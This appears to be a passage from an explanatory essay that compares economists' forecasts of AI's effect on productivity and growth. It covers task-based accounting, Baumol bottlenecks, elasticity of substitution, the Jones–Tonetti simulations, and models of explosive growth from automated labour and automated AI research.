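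Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?*, get a much higher number. They object that the 23 percent comes from computer vision alone, and that using it for a ten-year forecast assumes AI won't get any cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues had estimated that if computing costs kept falling at the recent rate of 22 percent a year, about half of the exposed tasks would be worth automating after ten years. If costs fell by 50 percent a year, the share would be about 80 percent.

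Aghion and Bunel use 50 percent. They also raise the labour saving to 40 percent by including an experiment in which programmers worked 56 percent faster. Acemoglu had excluded it because the programming task was so narrow. For exposure they use 60 percent, from a study of the abilities each job requires. This is probably their weakest number, since it is a share of tasks and they have to assume the share of GDP is similar.

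| | Tasks exposed | Share of those worth automating | Labour cost saved | TFP after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% higher |
| Arnon | 40% | 23% | 25%, rising to 40% | 1.5% higher |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% higher |

The last figure works out to 0.68 points a year over ten years. Using the lowest and highest values they consider plausible for each number, Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. As a check, they also look at earlier technologies. Productivity growth rose by 1.3 points in Europe during the electricity boom of the 1920s and by 0.8 points in the United States during the digital boom that began in the mid-1990s.

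The OECD's economists replace the share of tasks worth automating with a forecast of how many firms will use AI in their main activities. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, assume that AI saves 30 percent on exposed tasks. Exposed tasks make up 50 to 80 percent of the work in finance, software and other knowledge-intensive services, and about 10 to 30 percent in farming, mining and construction. About 30 percent of American firms will use AI in their main activities by 2034 if it spreads as slowly as electricity did, and about 60 percent if it spreads like mobile phones. The resulting gain in labour productivity is 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan, which have fewer of the most exposed industries and are expected to adopt AI more slowly. For TFP,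 Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, now put the American gain at up to 0.9 points a year.

Goldman Sachs also counts tasks. As Cunningham describes, its economists went through the work activities in more than 900 occupations and assumed that AI could handle those up to level 4 on a 7-point scale of difficulty. They left out physical and outdoor jobs. Their estimate of 1.5 points a year would make labour productivity about 15 percent higher after ten years of widespread adoption. Widespread adoption may be some way off, though. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* estimates that AI will add only 0.4 points to American GDP growth by 2034.

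Even an AI company gets fairly ordinary growth from this method. In November 2025 Anthropic estimated that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth and 1.1 to TFP growth. The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) notes that Anthropic used the same accounting framework as Acemoglu, with data on how people use its Claude models. Its TFP estimate is about 16 times his. BMO Economics reports that a few months later Anthropic lowered its labour productivity estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points.

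### Forecasting 2035 with the AI of 2023

The method's great advantage is that other people can check each number. Arnon could trace a doubling of the estimate to one category on a rating scale, which would be hard to do with a forecast based on a general sense of where AI is heading. But the numbers are based on AI that already exists, or existed a few years ago. The OECD's exposure ratings are for the language models of 2023, and its more generous scenario adds only the software that developers could build on top of those models. Arnon assumes that the savings grow, and Aghion and Bunel assume that AI gets cheaper, but neither forecast includes AI learning to do new kinds of tasks.

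Past automation suggests that this could be a serious omission. Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm typically hands a task to a machine as soon as the machine costs no more than the worker, so the firm saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the industries that Jones and Tonetti studied.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tries to put this kind of improvement into Acemoglu's formula. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions that took about 26 minutes on average, such as revising a financial report or analysing a test. Some worked alone, and others had one of 13 language models of different ages and sizes. Participants were paid per task, so Merali measured productivity by their earnings per minute. With AI, their basic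 earnings per minute were 81 percent higher. Newer models helped more, with each year of progress cutting the time for a task by about 8 percent.

Merali assumes that this continues. After five years, people with AI would be 2.75 times as productive as people without it, a gain of 175 percent, and Merali uses this as the average for the decade. The exposed share and labour's share of costs stay at Acemoglu's values. The 23 percent disappears, because running a language model costs so little compared with a professional's wages that Merali treats every exposed task as worth automating. The result is

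0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.20

or 20 percent over ten years, which is about 1.8 percent a year.

That is 28 times Acemoglu's estimate, but AI's future progress accounts for the smallest part of the difference. Leaving out the 23 percent multiplies the result by 4.3, starting from 81 percent instead of 27 multiplies it by 3, and five more years of progress multiply it by slightly more than 2.

The 175 percent is also a problem, because the formula uses the fall in costs, which can't exceed 100 percent. Someone who is 2.75 times as productive takes 36 percent of the time, a saving of 64 percent. (Acemoglu takes a similar shortcut, but with gains of 27 percent it makes little difference.) With 64 percent in the formula, the economy gains 7 percent, or about 12 percent if people keep spending the same share of their income on this work and so get much more of it. However, a total for the decade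 should arguably include progress up to the tenth year, which would raise the two figures to about 9 and 18 percent. So 20 percent is on the high side, but this doesn't undermine the paper's main point that, with better AI, Acemoglu's own formula gives a gain many times larger than his.

### How well the hard-task argument holds up

Acemoglu objects to this kind of extrapolation, arguing that large gains on easy tasks are poor evidence about hard ones. Some of Merali's results support him. On tasks that required several steps with other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, AI raised basic earnings by only $0.18 a minute, which was too little to distinguish from chance. On analysis and writing tasks, the gain was $0.83 a minute. However, the participants had only a chatbot with limited access to tools, so the experiment is a weak test of AI agents, which can operate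 the software themselves.

Other results are harder to reconcile with his argument. Expert graders marked the analysis and writing tasks out of 7. Professionals working alone scored 3.5 on average, while the best models working alone scored more than 6, even though there is no answer key for a good business report. Professionals who had access to the models made the best drafts worse, so they scored about 4.3 however good the model was.

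These tasks were short and self-contained, though. A consultant who has worked with a client for years knows things that nobody has written down, and the experiment didn't test whether AI could do the work without that knowledge. The same caution applies to the medical licensing and bar exams that AI Frontiers mentions as hard tasks AI has mastered. These exams have correct answers, so by Acemoglu's definition they are closer to easy tasks, even if the jobs they lead to are hard.

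### Which numbers are out of date

As of late 2026, advances in AI have made three of Acemoglu's four numbers out of date, some more clearly than others. The 23 percent figure was always a proxy taken from a different technology. Models are now so cheap to run that their price is rarely a good reason to leave an office task to people, though the cost of reorganising a company around them may still be.

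The 27 percent comes from studies of early chatbots. Merali's starting gain of 81 percent equals a saving of 45 percent, and the newest agents can do many tasks with hardly any human time. But a saving on one task may not turn into a saving for the firm. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites Danish administrative data in which chatbots had little effect on workers' earnings or hours.

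The 19.9 percent figure is out of date for office work because it rests on ratings of models that couldn't carry out long projects on their own. It is probably more accurate for physical work. In Arnon's version of the ratings, AI could do about 9 percent of construction workers' tasks and 3 percent of cleaners', and language models have done little to change that. Better AI gives no direct reason to revise labour's 57 percent share of costs.

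With 40 percent of tasks exposed, half of them worth automating and a labour saving of 45 percent, the formula gives a gain of 5 percent over ten years, or about 0.5 points a year. With 60 percent exposed, 80 percent worth automating and a saving of 64 percent, it gives 17.5 percent, or 1.6 points a year. Acemoglu's estimate therefore looks much too low, but Goldman Sachs's does not. Even if AI did every task in the economy and saved all the labour, the formula would give 57 percent over ten years, or 4.6 percent a year. A formula for small changes would no longer be reliable at that point, and it also leaves out any effect of AI on the rate of invention. Predicting growth of 30 percent a year therefore requires a different model of the economy, not just more optimistic inputs.

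## The case for slow acceleration: the tasks machines do not do

When machines get much better at a task, it becomes cheap, and people usually spend a smaller share of their money on it. Two hundred years ago, more than 80 percent of American workers were in farming. Today 2 or 3 percent are, as Jones mentioned on a Stanford podcast (McDowell 2026). Doubling farm productivity would therefore help the economy much less now than it would have then. Many growth economists expect something similar with AI. In their models, AI can eventually raise growth a great deal, but the tasks that people still do limit growth for decades.

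### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described this pattern in 1967. A simple example is an economy of 100 workers who produce only goods and care, in which people want one unit of care with every unit of goods. At first each worker can produce one unit of either, so 50 work in factories, 50 are carers, and the economy produces 50 units of each.

Over the next 50 years, factory workers become ten times as productive, a gain of 4.7 percent a year, while carers become no more productive. Most of the 50 factory workers become carers, because if they all kept their jobs they would make 500 units of goods, most of which nobody would want. With 9 people in factories and 91 in care, the economy produces about 91 units of each. That is 82 percent more than before, or growth of 1.2 percent a year. Carers have to earn as much as factory workers, so a unit of care now costs ten times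 as much as a unit of goods. This rising cost is the "disease", and it leaves people spending 91 percent of their income on care.

Over the next 50 years, factory productivity rises tenfold again, just as fast as before, but only eight more workers can leave the factories. Output goes from 91 units of each to 99, so growth slows to less than 0.2 percent a year. After that, better factory technology can add at most another 1 percent to output in total, because almost everyone is already a carer.

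### When every task is necessary

Real people are more flexible than this. They will put up with a bit less care if goods become very cheap. To allow for that, Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use a standard equation from growth theory. (Benjamin Jones is at Northwestern University. Charles Jones is the Stanford economist who drew the 2 percent line.) In a simple form, the equation is

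Y = (a₁X₁^r + a₂X₂^r + …)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Y is total output, each X is the amount of one task done, and each a is a weight for how important that task is. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how readily buyers switch between tasks when prices change. If one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another, buyers purchase roughly 10 × s percent more of it relative to the other. When s is 0, they buy tasks in fixed proportions, as in the example. When s is 1, they spend a fixed share of their income on each task. When s is between 0 and 1, a task that gets cheaper takes up a smaller share of spending.

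The equation is easiest to read when s is one half, because r is then −1:

1/Y = a₁/X₁ + a₂/X₂ + …

If the first task becomes unlimited, its term disappears but the others stay, so output rises only to a ceiling that depends on the other tasks. Economists use "weak link" to mean a necessary task that improves slowly. Michael Kremer built an early model of this kind in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

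Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth hasn't sped up. Power plants, by contrast, have become only modestly more efficient, and the laws of thermodynamics leave little room for improvement. Even a superintelligence might therefore do little for long-run growth if it could perfect some tasks but not others.

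The same chapter offers a possible explanation for why growth stayed at 2 percent through 150 years of automation. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Every newly automated task raises output, but the tasks machines already do keep getting cheaper, so people spend less on them. Growth settles at about 2 percent, and workers still earn around two thirds of all income even when machines do nearly all the tasks. This balance requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. If machines also keep improving at the tasks they already do, either growth or the share of income that goes to machines tends to rise.

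### What unlimited software would be worth

The equation also shows how much the economy would gain if AI could do some tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. Suppose these tasks make up a share x of output. In a competitive market, x is also their share of the sum inside the brackets. Since r is negative, their part of the sum falls to zero when they become unlimited, and the sum shrinks to 1 − x times its old size. Output is the sum raised to the power 1/r, which is s/(s − 1), so

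new output ÷ old output = (1 − x)^(s/(s − 1)) = (1/(1 − x))^(s/(1 − s))

When s is one half, the exponent is 1 and the formula is simply 1/(1 − x). These are the results for different values of s:

| Share of output that becomes unlimited | s = 0.2 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 10 times |
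| 99% | 3.2 times | 7.2 times | 100 times |

The first row is an example Jones uses in his talks. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited software would make the country about 2 percent richer. An unlimited supply of half of everything (s = 0.5) would double output. If that took 20 years, it would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth. Most of the gain comes at the end. Going from 0 to 90 percent multiplies output by ten, and going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies it by ten again, so growth in these models speeds up slowly at first and can then become extremely fast.

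With a lower elasticity, even enormous advances in AI raise GDP only modestly. Conversable Economist reports a calculation from Jones's article in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent. The formula gives the same figure when the elasticity, s, is 0.2.

That figure is probably much too low because the formula holds the amount of every other task fixed, as if everyone who used to do cognitive work stopped working. In the example with factories and carers, where s is 0, the whole gain came from workers who changed jobs. If the people and equipment that AI replaced all moved to the remaining tasks, and did them as well as those already there, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1 − x). With s at one half, unlimited software would then raise GDP by 4 percent instead of 2. With s at 0.2, replacing all cognitive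 labour would make the economy 2.4 times as large, instead of 19 percent larger. Spread over 20 years, the larger gain would add more than four percentage points to annual growth, and the smaller one less than one point.

The economy probably won't get all of that gain either, because a laid-off analyst won't be as good an electrician as someone who trained for the job. On the podcast, Jones said that people who lose the job they do best will move to the job they do second best, often for less pay, but he expects them to find one in the near term.

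### How easily one task replaces another

The results in the table depend heavily on s. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They have no direct measurement of how easily tasks replace one another, so they rely on studies of how easily machines replace workers. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues reviewed this literature and argue for an average of 0.3. Two other studies found higher values. Alwyn Young estimates 0.4 to 0.5, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7.

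Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits. When wages rise, firms can use more of what machines already make, and they can also give machines tasks that people used to do. The studies' estimates include both responses, but only the first depends on s, so s should be lower than the estimates. This is a good argument for a value below 1 but a weaker one for 0.3 in particular, because an upper limit of 0.7 also allows an s of 0.5. With 90 percent of the economy automated, the gain is tenfold if s is 0.5 and 2.7-fold if s is 0.3.

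They also look at what businesses pay for computing. The number of transistors on a chip has grown about 50 million times since the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of income should have risen enormously. The share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the internet boom, but has fallen to 3.0 percent since 2000, because prices fell faster than businesses found new uses for computers. That fits an elasticity below 1, at least for the kinds of computing available until now. An AI system that can take over a whole job may replace other inputs more easily than earlier computing did.

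### Seventy years of automation

To find out how much of past growth came from automation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade, which nobody records. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but instead made what they call a "heroic measurement" using ChatGPT's Deep Research tool.

The tool listed the essential tasks in each industry, including only those that people could do in principle and that the industry needed both in 1950 and now. For car manufacturing, the list includes assembling engines and installing windscreens. The tool then estimated how far each task was automated at ten-year intervals. Across American private business, machines did an average of about a third of tasks in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. They took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks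 each year, on average.

Jones and Tonetti combine these estimates with official data on output, wages and capital. They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with high labour costs first. The result is an equation for TFP growth:

TFP growth = baseline + machines' share of income × machines' lead over people

The lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. The baseline covers people's improvement and everything else. For private business since 1950, the equation is roughly 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, with growth rates in percent a year, so nearly all of the growth comes from the second term. Jones and Tonetti find it plausible that people have hardly improved. They suggest that a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate was in 1950.

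They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same pace after 1950 but had never taken on a new task. The tasks they already did would have become so cheap that machines' share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42 percent, and the second term of the equation would have nearly vanished. By this calculation, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth between 1950 and 2023. Growth continued because firms kept finding new tasks for machines, and people who expect explosive growth think this will happen much faster with AI.

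The 87 percent figure is imprecise because it depends on s. With s at 0.1, the minimum loss is 57 percent, and with s at 0.5 it is 134 percent, which would mean that TFP had fallen. The result depends even more on ChatGPT's estimates. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as it estimated, their lead over people could be as small as 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6, and little would be left of the case that automation drove growth.

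### Two simulations

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks and speed up both production and research. Jones and Tonetti run the model once with machines improving as they have across private business, and once with every industry behaving like the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

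In the first simulation, growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities for the last few tasks: machines eventually do everything, the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, or people always keep about 3 percent of tasks. Which one happens makes no visible difference for the next 75 years. Jones said on the podcast that the acceleration is so gradual that it hardly shows up in that time.

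After that, the paths diverge. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people always keep some tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. In the middle case, growth climbs over a very long time to about 19 percent a year. This case is also close to exploding. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in a single number, and growth explodes if that number is above 1. It is 0.95 in the first simulation, but their approximate formula gives about 1.3 if s is 0.5 instead of 0.3. The choice of elasticity may therefore decide whether growth explodes, not just when.

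Growth is much faster in the second simulation, passing 6 percent by 2030 and approaching 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible in reality, but in the model it means that the growth rate rises without limit. The dates are somewhat early because the simulated economy starts out growing at 4.2 percent a year, about twice the historical American rate.

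Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers may change, and they already have. The abstract of a January 2026 version put output 4 percent above trend by 2040 and 19 percent above it by 2060. In February, *Past Automation and Future AI* put machines' lead over people since 1950 at 5 points a year, according to a summary of a talk by Balsinde. By the end of March, the estimate was 3.6. The figures above are from that March version. In Jones's slides from May, growth in the first simulation is slightly faster, and the 2.5 percent figure is now 2.6. The second simulation, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", changed more, with growth in 2040 at 13 percent instead of just under 10.

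The first simulation's results have barely changed, but the second now includes growth of more than 10 percent within 15 years, which Moll and Imas advise people not to expect. Jones regards the two simulations as extremes and thinks the truth will probably be a mixture of them.

### Is the past a good guide?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, first objects that Jones and Tonetti's model contains hardly anything about AI. A growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. Jones and Tonetti fit the model's parameters to decades of earlier automation, and AI may change some of those parameters, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, adds that their data series end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could have had much effect on them. He thinks AI crossed a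 threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned from one task to others.

The second simulation partly addresses this. Jones's February slides included only the slow simulation. The fast one appeared in the version dated 29 March, less than three weeks after Coey's post. Jones also said in June that he no longer considers the 2 percent line a good guide to the next 30 years.

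But the fast simulation also draws on historical data. In the computer industry, machines took over about 4.2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. At that constant rate, they would need about 55 years to take over nine tenths of the tasks people do now. At 1.7 percent, the rate in private business, they would need about 135 years, and at 20 percent, a little over ten. No annual rate in the record since 1950 comes close to 20 percent, but a general-purpose AI that could learn most jobs would also be unlike anything in that record. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a model by Davidson and colleagues allows growth to explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

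### Working on the bottlenecks

In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks at once. Coey objects that inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks, because improvements are most valuable in tasks that are scarce and necessary. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) offers theoretical support for this, with a model in which machines get better at a task by collecting data on it. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, firms in the model put more capital into the ones with little data, and automation keeps spreading.

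Jones and Tonetti still have a single stock of ideas in the March version, so the objection stands, but it may matter less than it seems to. Firms have always had good reasons to work on their bottlenecks, and the historical automation rates already include the results. Car makers, for example, would presumably have liked to automate threading wires through a car body, but Jones says people still do this because it takes human dexterity. Directing research at bottlenecks would make growth faster than in the simulations only if AI made this research more successful than it used to be, or if firms put much more effort into it.

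Coey also suggests that AI could improve human work on the bottlenecks without replacing anyone. The model doesn't include this possibility, because either a machine or a person does each task, and a better machine never makes the person faster at it. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5 percent a year, a number they chose by introspection. If AI tools helped nurses and electricians improve by 2 percent a year, even an economy that always needed people for some tasks could keep growing at about today's rate.

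In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. In McDowell's transcript, Jones explains this with weak links. Radiologists do many things besides reading scans, and with AI's help on the easy cases they can spend more time on the hard ones. This supports the idea that the remaining human tasks become more valuable. It also supports Coey, since AI is making the same people more productive.

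### Copies of workers, and robots

The number of human workers grows slowly, but a company can run as many copies of an AI worker as its computers can handle. Coey therefore proposes adding "digital labour" to the model as a third input that grows with investment in AI. Jones accepts the premise, and said on the podcast that once a virtual remote worker exists, it could be scaled up a billion times.

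Copying alone doesn't remove a weak link, however. A billion copies of an excellent programmer make programming practically unlimited, which the formula for unlimited tasks already assumes. Software is 2 percent of GDP, so the direct gain is still small. The copies make a big difference if they can do the tasks that would otherwise hold the economy back, including physical ones, or invent machines that do them. Jones expects AI to help design better robots, perhaps over a decade of repeated attempts, and sees no reason why machines couldn't do every human task within 25 years. His former co-author Benjamin Jones is more sceptical. According to Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, he argues that automation always creates new bottlenecks that only people can solve.

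Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal, and playing professional sport. McCluskey expects robots much sooner, and expects them to bring growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. He predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks the economy needs in order to grow. He thinks the software for robots already learns well enough and mainly needs more data and computing power, and that the remaining work is fairly ordinary hardware engineering.

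McCluskey also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. That is true in Jones and Tonetti's model, where growth explodes if machines can do everything, whatever the value of s, but it is less clearly true of the real economy. Jones said in the podcast that the weak links in the current model are always people, but that land and natural resources could be weak links too. McCluskey expects limits on energy to slow growth after 2030. If energy is hard to replace and hard to expand, a low elasticity would still hold output back even if machines did all the work. But energy may be a much looser limit than human labor, because factories can build more solar panels and power plants.

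McCluskey thinks Jones and Tonetti's model would produce roughly his growth forecast with his own assumptions. He reads their slow simulation as implying that machines won't match people at general labour until the 2040s or later, whereas he expects robots to do so around 2030. He attributes almost all of the disagreement about growth to this difference.

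## The case for explosive growth: machines that replace workers and researchers

McCluskey expects robots to be able to do every human job by about 2030. Standard growth models produce growth of 30 percent a year once machines can replace workers cheaply enough. According to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, labour is probably the only important input that can't grow along with the economy. A richer country can use its extra income to build factories and buy computers, but not to add workers.

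### Machines that build machines

In an economy with a fixed number of workers and no new technology, where capital earns a third of all income, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 26 percent, because each worker has to look after twice as many. If people invest 25 percent of output in new machines each year and 5 percent of existing machines wear out, growth stops once the machines are worth five times a year's output. At that point, the new machines only replace the ones that wear out.

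Now suppose machines can do all the work, including building more machines. Doubling the machines then doubles output, so wear and tear never catches up with saving. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economists' models, give the growth rate in this case as

growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Output per unit of capital is in effect the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If this ratio is a third, growth with the same saving and depreciation is 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or about 3 percent. Growth rises to 20 percent if the ratio is 1, and to 30 percent if it is 1.4. So if each robot took three years to produce as much as it cost, an economy could run entirely on robots and still grow no faster than today's.

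Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how cheap AI workers would have to be to cause explosive growth. In their model, AI workers are as productive as the average American worker, and growth exceeds 30 percent a year if each one costs less than $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7). With a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000. To estimate the actual cost, they started from Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Hardware that could do as much cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, so an AI worker with software as efficient as the brain would only just have met the limit.

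The cost could be higher for several reasons. Carlsmith's upper estimates for the brain are about ten times as high, and at that cost the economy would have to save its entire output. The $15,000 figure is based on chips that last three years, but the formula ignores wear. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that depreciation of 30 percent a year doubles the necessary saving rate to 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have reached. An AI worker that moves things also needs a body, and an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000. But the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate the hardware would cost a tenth as much in a little over eight years. The calculation is therefore fairly persuasive for office work but much less so for physical work.

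Growth would speed up further if technology kept raising the number of machines that each machine can build. The number of robots might double in the first year and triple in the second. Scarce natural resources, which now account for less than 5 percent of income, would slow this down. If their share stayed the same and machines accounted for the other 95 percent, each point of TFP growth would bring 20 points of output growth, compared with 1.5 today. If resources instead became increasingly hard to do without, they would eventually stop growth. Trammell and Korinek don't expect that soon, because people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

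Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, works through a similar case with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do every task any person can, including physical ones through a robot. He imagines 100 million AI workers, roughly one for each advanced chip likely to exist in 2030, and doubles their number every year. If they all joined the 165 million human workers in the United States, the workforce would grow by 38 percent in the first year. With labour earning two thirds of income, output would grow by about 24 percent. Once AI workers far outnumbered people, it would grow by nearly 60 percent a year even without new capital, and faster as capital caught up. (Cunningham's own figure, before capital catches up, is a third.)

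Some economists object that essential tasks will still need people. Cunningham replies that they are describing a world without AGI. That follows from his definition of AGI, but it isn't evidence that AGI is near.

### Why ideas get harder to find

So far the machines have only done existing kinds of work in larger quantities. They could also do research. Growth economists describe research with an idea production function, which Charles Jones proposed in its current form in 1995:

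growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

A is the level of technology, R is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is above zero, which means the same number of researchers achieve a smaller percentage improvement as technology advances. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples from AI. Developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of data, and nobody can make those discoveries again.

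To keep technology (A) growing at the same rate, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, where R is research effort. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that λ/β, the return to research, is about a third for the American economy. Each doubling of technology therefore takes about three doublings of research effort, or eight times as many researchers. This would explain why growth has stayed at about 2 percent while the number of researchers has risen enormously. It also means that population limits growth, since the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population forever.

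### When growth speeds up without limit

A company that runs its researchers on computers doesn't have to wait for the population to grow. Suppose the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to the capital stock, K, and capital rises in proportion to output, which is A × K^α. Then K is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Putting K in place of R in the idea production function makes

growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

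If this exponent is positive, every advance in technology raises the growth rate. That happens when

λ/β + α > 1

Growth explodes only if the return to research and capital's exponent in production, α, add up to more than 1. Today each is about a third, so automating all research while people still do most of the production would not make growth explode. If machines also did nearly all the production, α would be close to 1, and almost any return to research would be enough. Using Bloom's estimate of the return to research, Erdil and Besiroglu put the minimum α at 0.68.

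Trammell and Korinek also consider an economy in which machines do the research but are poor substitutes for workers in production. For growth to explode there, the return to research alone has to exceed 1. With a return of a third and population growth of 1 percent a year, automating research would raise the long-run growth of technology only from 0.33 percent a year to 0.5 percent. But research could surge long before population became the limit, and some of it would presumably go into better robots. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly as many researchers as the world has now, if the software were as efficient as the brain. The number of AI researchers that existing chips could run has been doubling every ten months.

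When the condition for explosive growth holds, each doubling of technology takes less time than the one before. If the first took 16 years and the time halved with each doubling, any number of doublings would fit into 32 years. This is hyperbolic growth, and the date at which the curve becomes vertical is called a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. He treats the date as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before then.

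Whether the condition holds depends on the kind of research, because the return varies enormously. Trammell and Korinek report the estimates for the whole economy and for semiconductors, and Tadepalli those for software:

| Field | Doublings of technology per doubling of research effort |
|---|---|
| American economy | 0.33 |
| American economy, adjusted for researchers' falling average ability | 0.6 |
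| Chess software | 0.83 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 |
| Language models | 1.89 |
| Semiconductors | 5 |

The adjustment in the second row matters because a company could run many copies of its best AI researcher, while universities and firms have had to hire less able people as research expanded. The figures for chips and software may be too high, since both also benefited from progress in other fields.

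In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) connect such fields in one model. Progress in one field helps research in the others, and higher output funds more research. In their simulation, automating all software research and only 5 percent of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The economy-wide return of a third therefore does not by itself determine whether growth becomes explosive if AI first automates the fields with the highest returns.

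Other growth theories explain the steady 2 percent differently, and in some of them automated research achieves much less. Experiments may have to be done one after another, in which case adding researchers soon stops helping. Rapid invention may also discourage investment, because a firm profits from an invention only until a rival invents something better. Trammell and Korinek describe a model of this kind in which automating part of the research process slows growth. Automated researchers could also run short of data about how real factories and offices work, which accumulate only as fast as the economy grows.

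### AI research with a fixed number of chips

Building chip factories takes years, so the fastest feedback loop would run through software alone. AI would find ways to make AI more efficient, and the same chips could then do more research. Tadepalli asks whether this loop could keep accelerating without more computing power or more people.

Explosive progress would require AI to improve in two ways. It has to become able to do more research tasks, or the tasks left to humans will limit overall progress. It also has to do each task with less computing, or the same chips will be spread across more and more tasks. In Tadepalli's model, AI never does every research task, but progress can still explode if the share left to humans shrinks fast enough.

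The amount of AI work a chip can do has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. That gives a return of 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. The return for the range of tasks AI can do is 3.45. Tadepalli bases this on the length of the software tasks AI can complete, which has doubled about every four months since 2023. In 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The result depends mostly on how fast AI becomes more efficient, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

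The estimated return of 1.07 may also be too high, because it counts only staff as research effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues recommend counting computing power too, and cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If staff made up a third of research effort and computing power the rest, the return would be about 0.85, and progress would slow without more chips.

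Experiments could be an even tighter limit. By one estimate, about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. If automated researchers need experiments as much as human researchers do, a million of them would have to share the same chips. The evidence is inconclusive on whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments, and Tadepalli's model leaves out this limit.

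Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback loop more directly. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and calculate that each extra point has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for progress to accelerate by itself. They put the actual gain at around 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, based on how much engineers say AI speeds up their work. The loop is therefore currently too weak to make progress accelerate by itself, although they think it has been getting stronger. The calculation is rough, and engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them.

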